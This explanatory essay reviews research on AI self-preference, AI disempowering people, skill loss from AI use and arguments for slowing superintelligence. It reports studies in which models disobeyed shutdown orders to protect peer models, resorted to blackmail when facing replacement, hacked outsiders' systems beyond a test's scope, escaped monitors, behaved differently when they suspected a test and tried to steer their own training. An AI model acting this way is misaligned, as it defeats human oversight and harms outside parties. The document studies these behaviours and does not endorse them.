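Żatuchin, whose company measures how AI systems describe brands, also tested whether models favoured their own text. The analysis adjusted for how often the models overall chose each writer's text and how often each model chose machine-written text in general. After these adjustments, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3. The models seem to share a preference for machine-written text rather than each favouring its own.

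Familiarity might explain that preference. Żatuchin cites a finding that AI judges give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and models may well find one another's prose predictable. Another study in the same review compared answers of equal quality and found that, of 20 AI judges, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

Some newer models also show little bias towards their own name. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models graded transcripts. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude was the author. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more bias.

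Laurito and colleagues worry that AI agents with economic power would discriminate against humans in general. A shopkeeper can avoid the bias by asking a chatbot to write the advertisement, without changing the product. But if AI systems screened research papers and grant proposals, people who wrote in their own words might find it harder to get their ideas read or funded. This could curtail human intelligence even if no AI had that goal. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ today.

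### Would a model protect another model?

Researchers at two Californian universities tested whether AI models would obey an order that led to another AI's shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The models had information about their past interactions with the other AI, but nobody asked them to protect it.

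*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another AI. The highest reported rate was 99 per cent. The models did this more for an AI that had cooperated with them, though they also protected some that had not. They were also more inclined to protect themselves when another AI was present.

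This is better evidence of how models act than any ranking, because the models disobeyed an instruction. However, the 99 per cent is the highest rate, not a typical one. The experiments also set an AI's survival against a user's instruction, not a person's life. A model that refuses to delete another model would not necessarily let a patient die to keep it running. To find out, researchers would have to run experiments in which a person stands to lose something, and vary the size of the loss.

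Other tests did set models against people. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes experiments in which models with more freedom to act resorted to blackmail and espionage when they faced replacement. These results show a model can harm a person while protecting itself, at least in a scenario researchers designed to elicit such behavior.

### What do developers report about their newest models?

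Developers publish the results of their own tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated audit, which put Claude Opus 5.5 through about 2,000 simulated situations (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far when Anthropic released it in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it was much less likely than other recent models to do things that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

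In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic says the risk from misalignment is still low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

One reason for doubt is that the model often treats its situation as a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found that this belief had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how the belief changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. It could also behave worse, because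 it thinks nothing real is at stake.

OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI newsletter Transformer. In an addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company acknowledged that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in every setting. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes escape its monitors. The company regards the model's alignment as the main protection against harm, with monitoring as an additional layer. That reliance on alignment makes evidence about Astra's values more important, but the model's behaviour in tests is now harder to interpret.

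*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that many older Claude models strongly object to being retired and that newer ones object much less. Claude Opus 4 described "a tightening" at the thought. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but they may instead have learned in training to talk about retirement differently. The models' statements can't show which explanation is right, or whether any of these models would act to avoid retirement.

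Some of the most realistic evidence of how AI models act comes from tests that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5, without its usual safeguards, a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

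Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computers. The instructions had falsely told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare, though in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to cause one.

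Claude was not asked to choose between people and AI in any of these exercises. They more closely resemble the case Russell warned about, in which a capable system's objective leaves out something people care about. A model can harm people while pursuing a goal they gave it, even if it doesn't value machines above people.

### Role-play, imitation or learned aims?

In the contrived tests, a model may be role-playing. OpenBrain is also the name of the company in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI takeover, so a model that recognised the name might continue the story as it expected it to go. But role-play is reassuring only if the model can tell fiction from reality. In the four hacking cases, the models' instructions described real targets as part of a simulation.

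The models may also be imitating people. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the researchers who ran the shutdown experiments suggested models might have learned from human writing to protect others. The researchers also considered whether the cause was a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

Researchers could test these explanations by replacing the threatened AI with a person or a dog. A model that had learned human compassion should protect the person at least as firmly as the AI, while one acting out of solidarity with other machines should protect the AI more. Compassion would be much less alarming than solidarity, but a compassionate model could still disobey a legitimate order to shut down a dangerous system.

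The test setting could produce some of the results, because researchers often build tests around a temptation that seldom arises in ordinary use. A rate of 99 per cent in such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would do the same for a customer. Anthropic's audits now include longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which should help, but models may also get better at recognising realistic tests.

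Training may still have given some models aims of their own. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) finds signs of such aims and argues that the motives behind them are often good. GLM-5.3 reasoned that training must not reinforce a tendency to resist shutdown. Fable 5.2 sometimes tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged as an instrumental goal. It could make a model hard to correct even if its values were kind, which would matter because its developers might have got some of them slightly wrong.

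Today's results are also an unreliable guide to how a superintelligence would behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of what a model would do if it could take control, since even a model that wanted control would have reason to cooperate for now. Disobedience is easier to interpret, because it shows that current training does not reliably make models follow instructions, even simple ones such as shutting down a server.

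## Could human thinking weaken without any AI intending it?

People could lose power, and perhaps skill, through millions of sensible decisions to let a machine do a job because it does the job better. This may be harder to notice than a model refusing to shut down a server. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human control, even without a sudden leap in AI abilities or an AI that seeks power.

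### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they run badly when people are starving, untrained or in revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

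In their example, a customer in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee almost anywhere because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and he can pay for it because somebody wants his work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. If AI did all these jobs, including the customer's, coffee might become cheaper, but he would have no wage to spend on it.

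Ideas have also depended on people to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a belief could keep spreading even as it harmed the people who held it.

People's deliberate control would weaken too, because a strike does no damage when nobody needs the workers. Managers who dislike the trend may still have to follow it. If machines decide faster and better, a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't.

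### Following the tax money

Government revenue is one of the paper's clearest examples. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. University places cost it 5 a year and eventually bring in 8 through taxes on higher wages, so even a selfish finance minister would pay for them. A general strike that halved people's earnings and spending would cost the government 40, so the minister also has to listen to workers.

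AI then takes over most jobs. Revenue doubles to 200, but only 10 comes from ordinary people and the rest from companies that run AI. The university places still cost 5 and now bring in perhaps 0.5. The same strike would cost 5, or 2.5 per cent of revenue instead of 40 per cent. People have the same rights and the country is richer, but the minister has lost one practical reason to educate people and another to listen to them.

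The government could share the new wealth by paying everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend much on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden onto people's political power, which they must rely on entirely once they have lost their economic power. Meanwhile, AI companies would provide most of the government's revenue and could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. Elections might continue, but with ministers relying on AI to draft laws that few voters could understand.

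Kulveit and colleagues support this step with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in its army. We don't yet know what happens when a government needs neither its people's taxes nor their work, because no country has been in that position.

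People may stop learning a skill before a machine can replace it. A student who expects AI to translate everything by the time she graduates has little reason to spend five years on Japanese, and a translation agency that expects the same has little reason to train her. Good translators then become scarcer, which makes the machine more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

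### Would people notice in time?

Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control in this way if they had capable AI advisers aligned with them. They could ask these advisers how a reform would affect their power. Shareholders, directors and voters generally want to keep their power, so they would reject a plan that their advisers expected to leave them with none. They could also appoint AI representatives to defend their interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for a person.

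This reply offers more reassurance about humanity as a whole than about most individual people. Greenblatt accepts that some people might use AI to seize power from the rest. Even if nobody does, a shareholder's adviser can tell her how to vote at the company's next meeting, but a worker the company has just replaced has no vote there.

Defenders of the original argument also point to competition. Suppose one company tells its AI to win, and a rival tells its AI to win but to keep every major decision under human control. The first company could drive the second out of business even if the second company's directors understood the danger. How serious this is depends on how much human control slows a company down. A firm that is 3 per cent less efficient can often survive, but one that takes a week over decisions its rival makes in seconds may not. A law that binds both companies would remove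 the disadvantage, but rival countries have no government above them to pass one.

Chin and colleagues break control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and then intervening. A good adviser helps greatly with sensing and deciding. But in the tax example people lose their means of intervening. Strikes, for instance, no longer hurt anyone, and advice cannot replace them. Advisers would therefore be most useful early on, while governments and companies still need people.

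Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that speed up the loss of control and none that slow it down. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Workers who believe AI will make them powerless could likewise organise, vote or sabotage machines while they still have leverage. Jedlička does not predict that they will succeed, and he expects the fear of advanced AI to cause major disruption itself. If he is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but a violent struggle over AI could also end badly for the people who started it.

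### What happens when the help stops?

Resistance and good advice both depend on people still being able to judge what they are told. Researchers have begun to test whether AI weakens that ability, usually by letting people work with a chatbot and then taking the chatbot away.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat interface scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI. When the researchers took the chatbot away, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Other pupils used a version designed to protect learning, which gave them hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. They scored 127 per cent higher in practice than pupils without AI and showed little of the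 later harm.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test with 52 mostly junior software engineers, conducted as part of research at Anthropic. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a set of Python tools that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant finished the programs only about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

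From screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write everything from the start | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
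| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, Anthropic suggests a plausible explanation for the pattern. The engineers without AI may have learned to find errors because they made more of them and had to fix them alone. That is worrying for oversight, because a person who checks an AI's code has to be able to find errors.

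The engineers and pupils were learning something new, but experienced doctors may also lose skill they already have. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without the tool.

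The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, which might explain some of the fall. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference alone should have raised detection. More importantly, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If they hurried through examinations without AI, they may have kept their skill but used less of it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths they missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones.

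### Less effort, less skill or less ability?

A person can do badly without AI for several reasons. She may be able to solve the problem but not bother to try. She may have lost a particular skill or never learned it. Or her general ability to reason and learn may have declined, in which case she would also struggle with subjects in which she had never used AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured effort separately by letting people skip questions. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then faced three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, and the others solved 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped slightly more, but that difference could have been due to chance. In the third experiment,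 which tested reading, the AI group solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

People who used AI had less practice than those who worked without it, and they may also have become less willing to struggle. They would not have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Pay may have mattered too, because participants in the fraction experiments earned the same however many problems they solved. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

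The best explanation for the mathematics and programming results is that people never acquired the skills, while the Polish doctors may have lost a skill or put in less effort. None of these studies shows a fall in general ability. To look for one, researchers could randomly assign people to heavy or light use of AI for a year or two, then teach both groups a new subject without AI. If the heavy users learned more slowly even when researchers paid them well to try, the concern would be much more serious.

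### When AI improves learning

Chatbots can also help people learn, even without special safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

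Most of the students who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, and on average the AI group spent slightly less of its time writing and more reading. About 9 per cent of the users mainly had ChatGPT write for them. Their first essays got higher marks than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later.

Different incentives may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier ones. The undergraduates knew that their task was to learn, and their payment depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told the engineers that a quiz would follow but encouraged them to work as fast as possible. People may learn more from the same chatbot when they have a reason to learn. Most workplaces reward finished work, so the engineers' situation is more common.

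Good design can also help, as it did for Bastani and colleagues' pupils. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given no help. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) cites a trial in which a purpose-built AI tutor substantially improved learning in university physics, and another, with 117 students, in which ChatGPT improved their essays but not their knowledge.

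Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. A senior lawyer is better able than a beginner to compare the AI's draft with what she would have written herself.

### Are whole populations learning less?

Experiments can show how AI affects a few hundred people, but not how millions use it unobserved. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that students must solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were simply getting faster at mathematics, they should have become faster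 at both kinds.

In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high school students and 9 per cent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a separate college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when they worked unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

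Students seem to have remembered less as well. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would lower a 70 per cent chance of a right answer to about 64 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because many students were using AI.

This is strong evidence that students' habits changed, but weaker evidence about how much they lost. The supervised result rests on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. The homework and test records also came from separate datasets, so the researchers could not check whether the students who rushed their exercises were the same ones who later forgot the methods.

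Falling national test scores are much harder to blame on AI, because in some countries the decline began long before chatbots. In the international PISA tests, the average mathematics score of Finland's 15-year-olds fell from 548 in 2006 to 484 in 2022, and students took the 2022 test before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In the United States, the average mathematics score of 13-year-olds on a long-running national test fell from 285 in 2012 to 280 in the 2019–20 school year. AI might be making such declines worse, but scores that were already falling would probably have kept falling for a while without it.

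### Can AI change what people believe?

AI could also affect people's judgement by persuading them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies already test and adjust online content until people find it hard to put down. AI could find the psychological weaknesses that make this possible much faster, and could also refine conspiracy theories and extreme political ideas to exploit them. Societies slowly became warier of spam and online propaganda, but at AI's speed they might have less time to learn about each new trick.

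People may also be more easily persuaded by a machine they are fond of. Kulveit and colleagues note that a chatbot can easily supply patience and affection, and that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. Daily slanted advice from such a friend could influence them more than one good argument from a stranger.

These are forecasts, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much AI changes people's opinions. The same technology could also help people resist persuasion, since a reader can ask one chatbot to check another's claims.

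Changing one's mind is often a sign of good thinking, so persuasion is not always harmful. A voter who accepts a better argument, for example, has used her judgement. Persuasion is more dangerous if she can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one without asking the chatbot that persuaded her, or if most citizens get their arguments from a few companies' models.

### Handing over decisions

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects people to hand over personal decisions for the same reason that companies hand over work. He imagines an AI that acts in people's best interests and becomes so much better at choosing than they are that they would be foolish to ignore it. Their own ability to choose then weakens from lack of use. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers unable to manage alone.

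Relying on AI could make people more reliant on it. Suppose a man makes good decisions 70 per cent of the time and an AI does so 80 per cent of the time. By deciding for himself, he gives up 10 percentage points. Suppose that after ten years of following the AI's advice, he has slipped to 60 per cent and the AI has improved to 95. The gap would then be 35 points, so he would have even less reason to start practising again.

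Krook also assumes that no benefit can make up for a loss of autonomy, which is hard to accept for every decision. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. A passenger who tells such a car where to go has given up steering, but she still makes the major decisions about her life. His argument is more convincing for choices that shape what a person wants, such as whom to love or what work to do. He notes that the head of the dating company Bumble is exploring chatbots that would date each other to test their owners' compatibility.

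A person under a conservatorship can ask a court to end it. The singer Britney Spears got out of hers after 13 years. If everyone relied on AI to judge whether people were ready to decide for themselves, there would be no independent court left to ask.

### Could the loss become permanent?

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and the Polish study covered three months after the tool arrived. None of the three teams checked whether practice would repair the damage. The Polish centres could find out by switching off the tool for three months and seeing whether detection recovered. It probably would, at least in part, since people often relearn skills faster than they first learned them.

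A lost skill stays lost only if something stops people from relearning it, and on this point the argument about institutions matters more than the experiments. A student who skipped fractions can still learn them next year if her school teaches them and she has a reason to learn. If employers no longer want the skill, governments no longer gain from teaching it and the last good teachers have retired, the loss could pass to the next generation. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons to expect this, but their evidence comes from history and analogies such as oil states, and no experiment has tested it.

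Practising without AI to preserve a skill can also do harm. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If a hospital made its doctors do one examination in ten unaided, then by these figures they would find no adenoma in about eight patients in every thousand in whom they would have found one with AI. A hospital might accept that to keep doctors who can check the tool's work. But as the tools improve, unaided practice will harm more patients and become harder to justify.

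## Why do some thinkers conclude that AI should be slowed?

People can often relearn a lost skill, but they may get no second chance if an AI takes control. Some thinkers therefore want to slow AI down while people can still decide how it develops. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. It could permanently subordinate people, or kill them.
3. Nobody can yet ensure that it will have good values.
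4. If things went wrong, people could not undo the loss.
5. Delay would improve the odds of a good outcome.
6. So people should slow the development of the most advanced AI.

The conclusion follows only if better odds are worth more than what people lose by waiting.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society much more slowly. But the argument for slowing AI doesn't depend on a confident forecast. A government that saw a one in five chance of superintelligence by 2030 would still have reason to act early, since rival countries may need years to reach an agreement.

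Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Waiting too long is easier to recover from, because people could still build superintelligence later, although that would be too late for everyone who died in the meantime.

### Misaligned AI, or any superior mind?

How long a slowdown should last depends on the objection to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object to a superintelligence with the wrong values. So does OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, though he is much less certain of disaster. A reliable method of alignment would remove their main reason to wait. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks that even a superintelligence with good values would be humanity's master. A slowdown would address his objection only if people used the time to find a way to keep AI under their power, or decided not to build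 it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, holds a view closer to Sparrow's. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that even if a superintelligence treated people well, "the future would belong to it, not us". Aguirre adds that solving alignment would still leave many dangers. For example, a few companies could absorb most of the economy, and a country might go to war to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first.

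Aguirre wants to keep AI as a tool. He wants to avoid combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. This would still allow a program that is brilliant at designing medicines but useless at everything else, or one that knows about everything but acts only under supervision. He doesn't rule out building "wise and powerful benefactors" one day, but he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision after learning how to build them safely.

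A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 reflects both kinds of objection. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists have reached a wide consensus that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public has clearly given its support, or "buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives reasons ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to extinction.

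The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist. The Future of Life Institute lists Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama, and Steve Wozniak, who had once looked forward to living as a family pet to machines. The signatures show that the worry crosses political lines, but the signatories may not agree on what would count as consensus or buy-in.

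### "An Alien Mind"

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains why the people building AI can't yet vouch for its values. He published it on 6 September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He writes that researchers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and get a system they can study only piece by piece, much as neuroscientists study a brain.

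He separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, which is whether it acts decently when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. Developers can reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but the model may not follow the principles in situations that training left out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but went far beyond their task in other ways.

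Developers can also train a model on examples of good character, hoping it will behave similarly. Pachocki warns that enough further training on very hard goals can undo this. The model may learn to justify whatever achieves the goal with reasoning that still sounds decent, as people do when they rationalise.

Because no theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, OpenAI relies heavily on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company rewards results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, and OpenAI often has to supervise those. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

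He concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforce shared safety standards. He doesn't ask for an immediate halt. OpenAI is still trying to build an automated AI researcher, partly to work on alignment.

Pachocki has seen models that outsiders haven't, and his company could lose business by slowing down, so his doubts deserve weight. In the same week, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article also quotes a sceptic, the New York politician Alex Bores, who pointed out that OpenAI had worked against proposals for compulsory outside audits. That is a reason to distrust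 OpenAI's promises, but it doesn't reduce the technical problems.

Pachocki notes that advances in alignment have usually come together with advances in ability, which makes it less certain that delay would help. For example, nobody could monitor a chain of thought before models wrote one. If this pattern continues, a complete halt would also hold back safety research.

### A plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to avoid this problem by proposing a pause at a level where AI can help with alignment but can't yet overpower people. It is a fictional history of the years to 2040, meant as a recommendation and not as a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it by ten years.

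Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments locate nearly all the world's AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. AI improves under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of the most capable humans. Companies then put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in data centres secured against escape. People and AIs from other companies watch them. The safety of this stage depends mainly on containment, which would not work on a superintelligence.

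Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, argues in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that a few months would not be enough. A clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so tests might miss the worst failures. Researchers might have to stop and start again several times. Safe methods may also take longer, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more to build. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

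Alexander also gives reasons not to wait fifty years. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. China or the United States might hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Cheaper chips and better methods would eventually let many more people train dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases.

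Life during this slowdown would change faster than at any time in history. By 2037 the economy would have been doubling about once a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs. People would live on a government dividend and face the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Around 2040 the governments would also give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear missiles. The plan therefore addresses misaligned AI, but Sparrow would still regard the aligned AIs as people's masters.

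Kokotajlo's group puts the chance that governments adopt something like this at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He still prefers it to the current race, in which he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control.

### How many lives does a year of delay cost?

If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, people would die for want of it during any delay. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or some 0.75 per cent. Suppose that a superintelligence would either kill everyone or save everyone who would otherwise have died. Let p₀ be the risk that it kills everyone if people launch it now, p₁ the risk if they wait a year, and d the share of people who die while waiting. Of the people now alive, a share 1 − p₀ can expect to survive an immediate launch, and (1 − d)(1 −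 p₁) a delayed one. Waiting therefore saves lives if:

p₀ − p₁ > d × (1 − p₁)

When the risk is small, a year's delay has to cut it by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost while waiting. The required cut falls to 0.38 points when the risk is near 50 per cent, because about half of those who died while waiting would have died in the launch anyway.

If one counts years of life, the break-even point depends on how many years superintelligence would add. If it gave each person only ten more years, someone who died during the delay would lose those ten years, but an average person whom the AI killed would lose about 50, including the 40 they could already expect. The break-even point would fall to 0.15 points. If superintelligence let everyone live for many centuries, both would lose nearly the same amount, and the break-even point would return to about 0.75.

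Delay seems much easier to justify if future generations count, since extinction would prevent their lives and a year's wait would hardly affect them. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, as Greenblatt roughly estimates, and only deaths count, a delay has to reduce the risk of takeover by twice as much to be justified as it would if everyone died. But if permanent subordination is itself a serious loss, the harm to survivors also counts in favor of delay.

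| What one counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if failure kills everyone | 0.75 points |
| Years of life, if success adds ten years each | 0.15 points |
| People now alive and 1,000 times as many in future | 0.00075 points |
| People now alive, if a takeover kills half and the rest lose nothing | 1.5 points |
| The same, if subordination is half as bad as death | 1 point |
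| The same, if subordination is as bad as death | 0.75 points |

By the first of these measures, a little over 7 per cent of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, and somewhat more allowing for their ageing. If Kokotajlo is right that his plan would reduce the danger from more than 50 per cent to about 15 per cent, the delay is easily worthwhile. If the danger today were only 10 per cent, a ten-year delay that removed it completely would barely be worthwhile. But the plan's human-level AIs might cure many diseases during the delay, which would reduce the number of deaths.

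The break-even point also differs by age, so people's interests conflict. In rich countries, roughly one in twelve 85-year-olds dies within a year, compared with fewer than one in 5,000 ten-year-olds. An 85-year-old who cared only about surviving would accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk from AI by about 8 percentage points, while a ten-year-old with the same priority should accept it for a cut of less than 0.02 points.

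### Roulette or surgery?

Bostrom did much to publicize the danger of superintelligence, but he now argues that people alive today may benefit from building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

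He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

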